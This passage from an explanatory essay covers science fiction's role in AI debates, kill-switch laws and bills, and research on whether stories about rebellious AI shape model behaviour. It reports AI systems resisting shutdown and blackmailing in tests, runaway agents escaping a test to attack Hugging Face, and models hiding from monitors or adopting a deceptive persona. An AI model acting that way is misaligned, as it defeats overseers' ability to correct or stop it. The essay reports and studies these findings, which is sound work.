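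The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that people make these comparisons because they judge an unfamiliar danger by whatever examples come easily to mind, and history offers very few cases of a new technology threatening everyone. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, he finds experts doing the same. The investor Ian Hogarth, for instance, referred to *Jurassic Park* in an essay warning about the race to build very powerful AI. Drezner is surprised only that people don't mention the Terminator more often.

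Journalists still went back to the films in 2026, when they had real incidents to report, although on this explanation they should need the films less as such incidents accumulate. On 20 September, the American radio network NPR broadcast a discussion of AI in cinema by Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, with "Hollywood saw it coming" in its title. NPR wrote in its summary that the old stories of killer AI now "feel more real than ever". Associated Press critics had published a retrospective on AI films in July.

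In these cases, the news about AI came first and made old films seem more believable, so the coverage is poor evidence that films created the worry. The NPR title also gives Hollywood too much credit. The BBC article says that science fiction gets some things right only "very rarely", and a programme about past films naturally features the ones that now look prophetic. In films, a hero may have to find a central computer to stop an AI, but the attack on Hugging Face, for example, ended without that.

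Journalists also sometimes overstate the research. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* states that entertainment "strongly shapes" people's perceptions of AI, citing a survey by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. This is probably the survey by Nader and colleagues, which found only a correlation.

### Whether the films distort policy

Some opponents of AI regulation say that films have pushed governments towards bad policies. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) blames hostile portrayals for a policy debate focused on "an endless parade of horribles". The policy analyst Neil Chilson said on a Lawfare podcast that American AI policy was muddled because ChatGPT seemed like a person and so played on fears that films such as *The Terminator* had already planted. Perault and Woods (2024),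 in *Governing Robophobia*, argue that a human bias against robots and algorithms could harm policy, whatever its source.

Critics with this view conclude that lawmakers should correct for the influence of science fiction before they consider a pause in AI development, a legal moratorium or a licensing agency. They add that a moratorium may be hard to lift once people are used to it, and that licences could slow innovation. Both objections are serious, but neither depends on science fiction's influence.

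The argument about films also assumes that the films turn people against AI and that public fear then produces the policies. The evidence for both claims is thin. The 2020 American survey found no overall link between watching science fiction and opposing AI. *The Terminator* opened in 1984, but decades of films about hostile robots had not produced a moratorium, and Boak and O'Brien described Congress in October 2023 as still in the early stages of debating AI safeguards. The debate became urgent after ChatGPT appeared and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton began to issue warnings.

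Prominent people in the technology industry signed the best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023. They have seen the films too, but a critic who says the films influenced them would still have to show what is wrong with their reasons, because an idea from a film can be right. Opponents of regulation can also use the association with films, as the Washington Examiner's writer did in attacking the AI Kill Switch Act.

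In *Science Fiction and AI*, Rosborough (2021) asks how far lawmakers should base regulation of a new technology on myths that literature has attached to it, and connects the question to a presentation that the law professor Nicolas Petit gave to a European Parliament committee. The Parliament had cited Asimov's laws in its 2017 resolution, so fiction certainly influenced at least the resolution's wording.

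Another complaint is that dramatic dangers distract people from ordinary ones. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as harms that AI tools already cause. Reynolds applies the point to war, arguing that people who imagine a metal skeleton may overlook software that sorts data and suggests targets. The company Palantir says Ukraine already uses such software.

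This kind of distraction is plausible, but Biden's order is a counterexample. Biden watched a film about a murderous AI and then signed an order that dealt with deepfakes, privacy, civil rights and workers' rights as well as the safety of the most powerful models. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House on these everyday harms, and the film evidently did not stop it from addressing them. Reynolds quotes officials but does not compare how much attention they paid to ordinary military software with and without the Terminator in mind. The distinction between the dangers shown in films and present harms has also become less clear. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was an ordinary computer intrusion by runaway AI agents.

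Defenders of science fiction reply that it helps people engage with questions they would otherwise leave to specialists. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* makes this case with *The Terminator*, and also cites *Blade Runner* as prompting viewers to ask what it is to be human. The literary scholar Nina Beguš told Scientific American that fiction can be a "public space for experimentation and reflection". Even Reynolds accepts that invented scenarios can help military analysts break habits of thought.

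*WarGames* is the strongest evidence on this side. Ware's technical warnings had circulated for years, but Reagan asked his question after seeing the film. Carpenter's finding that shared references helped opposing groups talk is also evidence for this side. However, a story helps most with questions that come up in its plot. An official who remembers HAL can easily imagine disconnecting one computer on one ship, but the film doesn't help with a stolen copy of a model, or with a company that disputes the government's reasons for a shutdown.

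The defenders also charge that people call a risk science fiction to avoid discussing it. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Robopocalypse*, for example, asserts that "we are no more likely to be menaced by machines than by vampires". That comparison is less convincing now that AI agents have attacked a company. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* puts AI catastrophe among "imaginary catastrophes" and traces the pattern to films about nuclear war. It also argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology so far that could destroy humanity. The history of cinema is irrelevant to that claim, which can be tested against evidence about what AI can do.

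The Geneva meeting is the best evidence that this kind of dismissal happens in real negotiations, though the account comes from one observer at one event. The humanitarian organisations that first turned Sharkey away are a more troubling example. These professional campaigners rejected his warning partly because it resembled a film, something Vicsek and Pinter had only suspected was happening. But the organisations were worried about what other people would think, and did not necessarily doubt the danger themselves.

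## Kill switches in law and legislation, 2017 to 2026

A law on kill switches has to specify who must be able to stop which machine, and when. Legislators in Europe and the United States have been drafting such rules for about a decade. Headlines often mention a kill switch, but the texts mostly set out duties and procedures.

### From Asimov to a stop button in Europe

The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics draws on fiction, beginning with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. It then treats Asimov's laws as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. The 2016 draft, by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, had added that this would hold until robots became self-aware, if they ever did, but the Parliament dropped that condition.

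An annex to the resolution contains a model licence under which designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The licence was already in Delvaux's draft, and when a committee approved that draft in January 2017, CNNMoney reported in a headline that Europe was calling for mandatory kill switches on robots. The resolution could not make anything mandatory, since it was only a request for the European Commission to propose legislation.

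The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, arguing among other things that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. This is one of the few cases in which specialists accused a legislature of taking a specific proposal from fiction, but they were objecting to legal personhood, not the kill switch.

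Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not mention Asimov or kill switches. It also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses the common problem of nobody knowing who may order a stop.

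"High-risk" covers uses such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and controlling medical devices. A bank employee who halts a program that is wrongly refusing loans would be using Article 14 as intended, even if the program does not resist or have goals of its own.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

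Article 93 of the Act comes closer to the wide meaning of "kill switch". It lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

### California's "full shutdown" and the Seoul commitments

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any model whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have needed this ability before training began. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed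 a similar ability to cut off a customer's models.

The words "controlled by a developer" came out of a dispute about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of these models feared that the bill would make them responsible for shutting down copies on other people's computers, and Scott Wiener narrowed the clause in June 2024. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued in Fortune that August that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source work, because programmers would not build on a model that someone might delete. The amended text gave nobody the power to delete a downloaded copy, so the familiar name made the control sound much more powerful than it was.

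Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a shutdown capability.

The press also described the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as including a kill switch. CNBC and Fortune both used the term in headlines, and Fortune's also mentioned Terminator-style risks. Each company promised to set thresholds for risks it considers intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below them. The commitments are voluntary, and each company interprets them for itself. They do not require a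 mechanism for stopping a model that is already running, and do not use the words "kill switch".

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers, and what they must be able to do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The term "kill switch" appears only in the short title. The bill's main section, headed "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework", gives powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

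The bill applies to an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A company has to meet both thresholds, although Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* describes them as alternatives. A laboratory with an expensive new model and no sales would therefore be outside the law, at least at first. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

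Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- Stop the system from producing output.
- End users' access to it.
- Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk.
- Shut the system down.

Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, matched to how severe and immediate the danger is. Before suspending a system, a company might slow it, give it less computing power or disable one of its abilities. It might also move a service that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which might keep a hospital or power company from losing a service without warning. But the bill does not require the Secretary to adopt any of these measures, and the steps from slowing to shutdown would depend on rules that officials have not written.

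### What would trigger a federal order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of the four kinds of "covered incident" listed in the bill had occurred.

| Covered incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one | None |
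| Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

The power applies only after an incident has happened, so a forecast of danger would not be enough. Lieu (2026), in the opinion article *AI is already too powerful*, describes it more broadly, as applying to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". In another respect the power is broader than Lieu suggests, because the bill sets no minimum level of harm for loss of control. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that gets hold of its own weights without permission, but lists them after the word "including", so other unintended goals could also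 count.

An order has to be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Federal officials must then check that it has. The company must also preserve the model's weights and operating records. Investigators would need the system as evidence, so nobody would destroy it the way the heroes of *Terminator 2* destroy the last chip.

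A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just meets the revenue condition takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from that system. For a company taking in $50 billion a year from a system, or $137 million a day, the same fine would be about 15% of that revenue, and paying it might be cheaper than shutting down. The government could also ask a court to enforce the law.

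### The incidents behind the bill

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents and the government's June order against Anthropic. It says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

The bill's text does not clearly cover either of them. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The bill's definition of red-teaming includes a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they left that environment. But the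 bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", and the argument does not address the unreleased model.

The June order came after Amazon researchers found a way around a model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Finding a weakness does not show that a system is pursuing an unintended goal, so the Secretary would have struggled to call the discovery a covered incident.

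Timing helps to explain the gap, because the sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Lieu and Moran had evidently been working on a kill switch bill already, and the incident gave them a strong reason to introduce it. The exclusion for testing also has a sensible purpose, since companies would test less thoroughly if every alarming result could lead to a federal shutdown order. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a system gets out of its test environment, which would cover the incident.

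### The calls of September 2026 and the bill's status

Demands for a mandatory switch increased in September, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the risk of AI causing human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress, and Hall writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him.

In an interview the BBC published on 14 September, its economics editor asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, whether the company could pull the plug on its systems. Clark replied that most laboratories, including Anthropic, had ways to do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Jack Clark* that he then asked whether governments should require companies to have a kill switch, and whether that switch is "verifiable by a third party". Clark was raising a question for legislators more than proposing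 a law, and said he was asking because of how real AI agents had behaved that summer.

Three senators were promoting AI bills in the same week. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a broader bill on security, civil liberties and jobs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators of both parties expected none of the bills to pass soon. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

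On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent for his proposal, which Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls the AI Emergency Button Act. This shortcut fails if a single senator objects, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. In Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul calls it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day without first hearing from the people who work in it. Kennedy said his Republican colleagues did not want to regulate AI at all.

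At the start of December, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu as chair of their caucus on 18 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in the last weeks of its term. If Congress does not, the bill lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January, and Lieu would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Speaking in Washington on 1 December, Lieu also promised a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. Lieu told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated" (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*).

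### What fiction contributed

The name probably owes more to machinery than to films. American politicians had already argued about two kinds of kill switch besides the factory switch. In 2010, critics of a Senate cybersecurity bill called it an "internet kill switch", and in 2014 California passed what the press called a kill switch law, which required smartphones to have a way to disable them if stolen. Lieu's article compares the AI version to the switches in manufacturing plants, subways, power grids and jet skis, and to the remote erasure of a stolen iPhone. The picture above Hall's article contains no robot and shows an arm reaching for the lever of a large power switch.

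Someone who has seen HAL disconnected may find the name more natural or more urgent, but there is no evidence in the record that this affected the choice of name. The name is still misleading because it suggests one device that stops everything, like the "little gear" in President Trump's remark, when the bill mainly creates a chain of legal decisions and a set of partial restrictions.

Film references are easier to find in the commentary. The day after Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, described a switch for an AI that "turns into Skynet and decides to slaughter the human race", then admitted to exaggerating a bit. Charles added that the government could presumably also use the switch against robots that travel through time to kill John Connor, the hero of the *Terminator* films. Yona also opened with the films and ended by taking nervous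 comfort in Skynet being fictional. In September, Fox News put "'Terminator' fears" in its headline about Kennedy's bill, and Lower (2026) also used the film's name in a headline, *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, while reporting that Republican leaders regarded the alarm about AI as a political hoax.

Other outlets covered the bill without mentioning the films. Rozen's Reuters report, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026), began with the new federal power and OpenAI's announcement, as did Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Nobody has counted the coverage systematically, so it is unclear which approach was more common, but these examples show that reporters could easily explain the bill without Skynet and that the writers who used it were often joking.

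The sponsors do not mention fiction in their stated reasons. In their press release, they rely on the two incidents and on the AI Policy Institute's finding that 86% of voters want a guaranteed off-switch. They say voters support "this exact kind" of capability, which overstates the finding because the poll specified no mechanism. The supporters quoted in the release talk about brakes, national security and tests in which models tried to disable their oversight.

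Lieu's account of the runaway agents also differs from the usual rebellion plot. The model had no malice, Lieu writes, and "was just trying to finish its homework", which "should scare you more, not less". He compares it to a child he sends to buy milk with too little money, who comes home without the milk, whereas an AI agent might rob a bank to make up the difference. The comparison resembles Stuart Russell's joke about fetching the coffee, but Lieu could have come up with it from the incident alone.

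A sponsor who wants votes has good reason not to mention the Terminator, even if it inspired the bill, but the bill's contents give some evidence of its origins. Two of its triggers, resisting a shutdown and hiding from monitors, resemble scenes in films, but they also match behaviour that researchers have reported in tests. The bill would cover a commercial version of M-5, which interferes with Kirk's order to disconnect it. It would probably not cover Skynet, Colossus or the computer in *WarGames*, because armed forces run all three and do not sell access to them. Legislators trying to prevent the films' best-known disasters would be unlikely to leave out military computers.

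### Objections and replies

The bill does not let the government shut down AI "on a whim", although Charles's headline accuses the sponsors of this. The Secretary has to find that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, act proportionately and report to Congress, and a court can review the result. But the definition of loss of control is loose enough to give an ambitious official a lot of discretion. The company must also obey while it appeals, first to the same Secretary who gave the order. The public might learn little about the reasons, because under the bill, freedom of information laws don't cover the non-public information that companies submit.

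Lieu replies that the government already has this power in a worse form. In June it used an export rule to stop Anthropic's models, with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and what Lieu calls "a shutdown felt around the world". This is a good argument for written procedures but a weaker one for this bill, which would add a new power without repealing the old one. A government that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use the export rule.

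Another objection is that hasty regulation will damage a useful industry. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, supported Paul, arguing that Congress needs to understand the subject better first. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the House bill, answers in the sponsors' press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust systems that their makers can stop. Paul objected mainly to passing a law without hearings, and this objection applies less to the House bill, which has gone to a committee.

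Open-weight models are a harder problem. A company that only publishes weights for download may not count as offering a hosted service, and might never earn $500 million from the model. The bill directs the Secretary to consider how developers make their weights available when updating the definitions, so later rules could cover more of these companies, but no rule would enable them to switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Supporters can fairly reply that the largest hosted services have the most users, and that a law can be worth having without covering every case. That argument holds for accidents at a big company, but not for a stolen model or one that has copied itself elsewhere. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that stopping AI on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

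A law with such a confident name may make people feel safer than they are. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that clever models can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that they "have already been caught trying all three". Lieu and Moran anticipated some of this by making sabotage and concealment grounds for an order. But a system that hides successfully will not trigger an order, and a company that notices an incident has 15 days to report it. Norbert Wiener warned that operators may not know in time when to turn a machine off, and the same applies to the Secretary.

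The bill also does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. The Secretary could investigate a company at any time, but the bill would require an inspection only after the government has ordered a shutdown and the company has reported that it obeyed. Letting a third party verify the switch, as Clark suggested, would fill this gap. Outsiders could, for instance, watch a company stop a running system in regular drills.

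## Whether stories of rebellious AI affect AI models themselves

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act when an AI system sabotages an order to shut down. Some researchers think that stories about machines sabotaging such orders could make real models more likely to do it. If they are right, fiction affects control over AI even if it has never changed a voter's or a legislator's mind.

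### How a model could learn the role

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. To predict text well, the model needs some representation of how many kinds of characters speak and act, from forum users to spaceship computers. In post-training, developers adjust the model to answer as a helpful assistant.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing whatever character fits the conversation so far, without settling on one in advance. If a user asks it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it does not choose one, and regenerating its final answer may produce a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. The rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself is a stock character in science fiction, so a suitable prompt can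 lead a chatbot to play it. The chatbot can do this without any wish to survive, but it could still cause harm if it can send emails or use other tools while playing the part.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and that a model fills in the rest from what it has read about AIs. They name the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models. In one demonstration, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This is a standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's post-training taught it to the model. Because the opening words invited a villain, the demonstration shows only that the model can play one, not that it usually does.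 Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Misalignment is AI behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, popularised the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" with a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. The term describes the worry that a model trained on predictions of AI misbehaviour may learn to behave as predicted.

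Turner noticed that much of AI models' misbehaviour closely matches what people had already described online. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he allows for three explanations: the writers may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the writing may have helped cause the behaviour. He called this last idea "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

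Blaming science fiction for rebellious behaviour in AI models requires showing that stories of rebellious machines are in the training data, that such text changes how a finished model behaves, and that the fiction has more effect than news or safety research describing the same behaviour. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

Models almost certainly learn from fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older language model, one trained with novels and one without. The version trained on fiction was better at predicting hidden personal pronouns in Wikipedia articles, which suggests that novels help a model keep track of people. Keeping track of people is very different from learning to resist shutdown, so the other two steps need experiments on behaviour.

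### Adding good and bad AIs to the training data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compared four small models, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a list of blocked terms removed about 9% of the text, including most discussion of AI and its fictional villains, such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

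Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The harmful action usually offered an advantage, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios matched situations in the artificial documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
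|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect than documents about badly behaved ones. Adding more of the latter made no difference on the textbook scenarios, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of such material. A model that guessed at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so a small model's confusion may partly explain scores of 45% and 51%, but the fall to 9% is much harder to explain that way.

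The benefit lasted through post-training. When Tice and colleagues told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, removing every story about rebellious machines from the training data could be a mistake.

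The experiment used multiple-choice questions and models far weaker than current commercial ones. Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues also did not repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. Their experiment is good evidence that training on writing about AI can change a model's answers, but it does not show how a capable agent would act when someone tried to switch it off.

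### Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs

Anthropic has tested the idea on larger models. In 2025 it published tests that placed models from several developers in invented workplace dilemmas, where they sometimes chose harmful actions such as blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried several remedies.

As one remedy, researchers had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens, or word fragments, of these stories, followed by ordinary conversations. This model misbehaved less in the tests than one trained without the stories. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not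 target the situations in the tests, so the model was not simply copying the right answer.

Kutasov and colleagues also added about 12,000 stories in which characters handle criticism and difficult conversations calmly, with narration explaining their thoughts. This reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know which feature of the stories mattered, and any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

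Training without fiction was also effective. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour to about zero. Examples of a model behaving well in situations like the tests reduced it only from 22% to 15%, but adding the model's reasons to those examples reduced it to 3%. These figures are averages across three tests, so they are not directly comparable with the fall from 65% to 19%. They suggest that explaining why an action is right matters more than putting the explanation in a story.

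### What Anthropic said about science fiction

Anthropic's statements about the cause were more complicated than the headlines. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed gaps in safety training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, and very little covered agents that use tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining and treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. They wrote that it "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction.

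Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, also traces the problem to the pretrained model and to later training that failed to correct it, but does not single out science fiction as the source. A post on X described a broader source, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers news stories, forum arguments and research papers as well as novels.

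Much of the press narrowed Anthropic's explanation to fiction. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, gave fictional stories online as the reason. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted Anthropic's broader wording despite the narrower headline. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* was more careful, saying the responses "may have originated" in patterns in the training data, particularly stories.

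Some of the training conversations resembled the tests, but the stories did not, which is why the stories' effect was surprising. The Next Web (2026) conflated two of the experiments when it reported that the fictional AIs in the new training data faced the same kinds of situations as in the tests and chose differently.

The headlines had some basis, since the study mentions science fiction. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether science fiction caused the problem, for example by removing it from the pretraining data and leaving the news and research in. Good stories worked as a remedy, but that does not show that bad stories were the cause.

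### Fiction compared with other writing about AI

The most direct evidence on how much fiction contributes to AI models' behavior comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which describes a way to estimate how strongly each passage of training text affected a particular answer. The study traced three answers from an early AI assistant, including one in which the assistant said that it did not want to be shut down and enjoyed living and learning. The passages that most influenced that answer were largely science fiction about lifelike machines, often ones that wanted to survive.

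For the other two answers, about making paperclips and becoming superintelligent, the influential passages were almost all from articles about the dangers of powerful AI. One passage included the argument behind Stuart Russell's joke about fetching coffee. Fiction therefore seems to have mattered most for the answer closest to HAL's plea, while non-fiction mattered most for the more strategic answers. Three answers are too few to generalize from, and the method is an approximation that does not cover post-training.

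Research on AI misbehaviour can have the same effect as fiction. Transformer cites Anthropic's report that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published experiments. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the persona.

Tice and colleagues' main experiment cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing, because their artificial documents included science fiction and film summaries alongside research papers and news articles. They tested fiction separately as a remedy, using 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being. Both sets worked much less well than the documents focused on AI behaviour. They suggest that stories spend many words on scenery and plot, and that a small model may not connect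 a kindly companion with a high-stakes decision. The focused documents also had an advantage because they resembled the test questions more closely.

Even stories that contain no AI may influence a model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without this training, the rate with rude users was 0.3%.

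The researchers also found that the model picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. If this holds for fictional machines, HAL may be a worse influence than the Terminator, because it is courteous and useful until the crew plans to disconnect it. Nobody has tested this comparison. The experiment also gave a finished model a concentrated set of stories, whereas *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a tiny part of the text used in pretraining.

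### Later training, goals and responsibility

One objection is that post-training can outweigh what a model learned from stories. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026), which argues that narrative patterns shape what models write, concedes that later training suppresses or redirects these patterns and that their influence is hard to isolate. Anthropic's results partly support the objection, because every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But earlier models failed in situations their post-training had not covered, and developers cannot cover every situation in advance. A perfect score on one well-known test is also weak evidence of how a model would perform on unfamiliar tests.

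A science fiction writer who read Transformer's article objected that a machine with goals could find its own reasons to resist shutdown without having read any novels. The 2025 tests are consistent with this, because Anthropic deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. One model reasoned that it could no longer serve its given purpose if it were decommissioned.

Goals alone do not explain all the results, however. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the goal was the same. Presumably, the new name weakened the link to the character that post-training had taught. The influence study also found no sign that plans or strategies in the training text influenced the assistant's answers, but described this as only weak evidence against planning. Both explanations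 can be true, and they are hard to separate because the training data includes the argument about goals. A more capable model might depend less on imitation, in which case better stories would not be enough.

Blaming fiction can also shift responsibility to novelists and away from the company that chose the training text and decided what to correct. This criticism is fair of some of the headlines but less so of the study, which put the main fault in Anthropic's own safety training. A developer that finds a source of bad behaviour in its training data is still responsible if it leaves that source in place.

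Developers could also filter stories of harmful AI out of the training text, or label them as bad examples so that a model learns to tell them apart. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model that saw them late chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other. A company could therefore correct an existing model without retraining it from scratch or asking authors to stop writing about rebellious AI.

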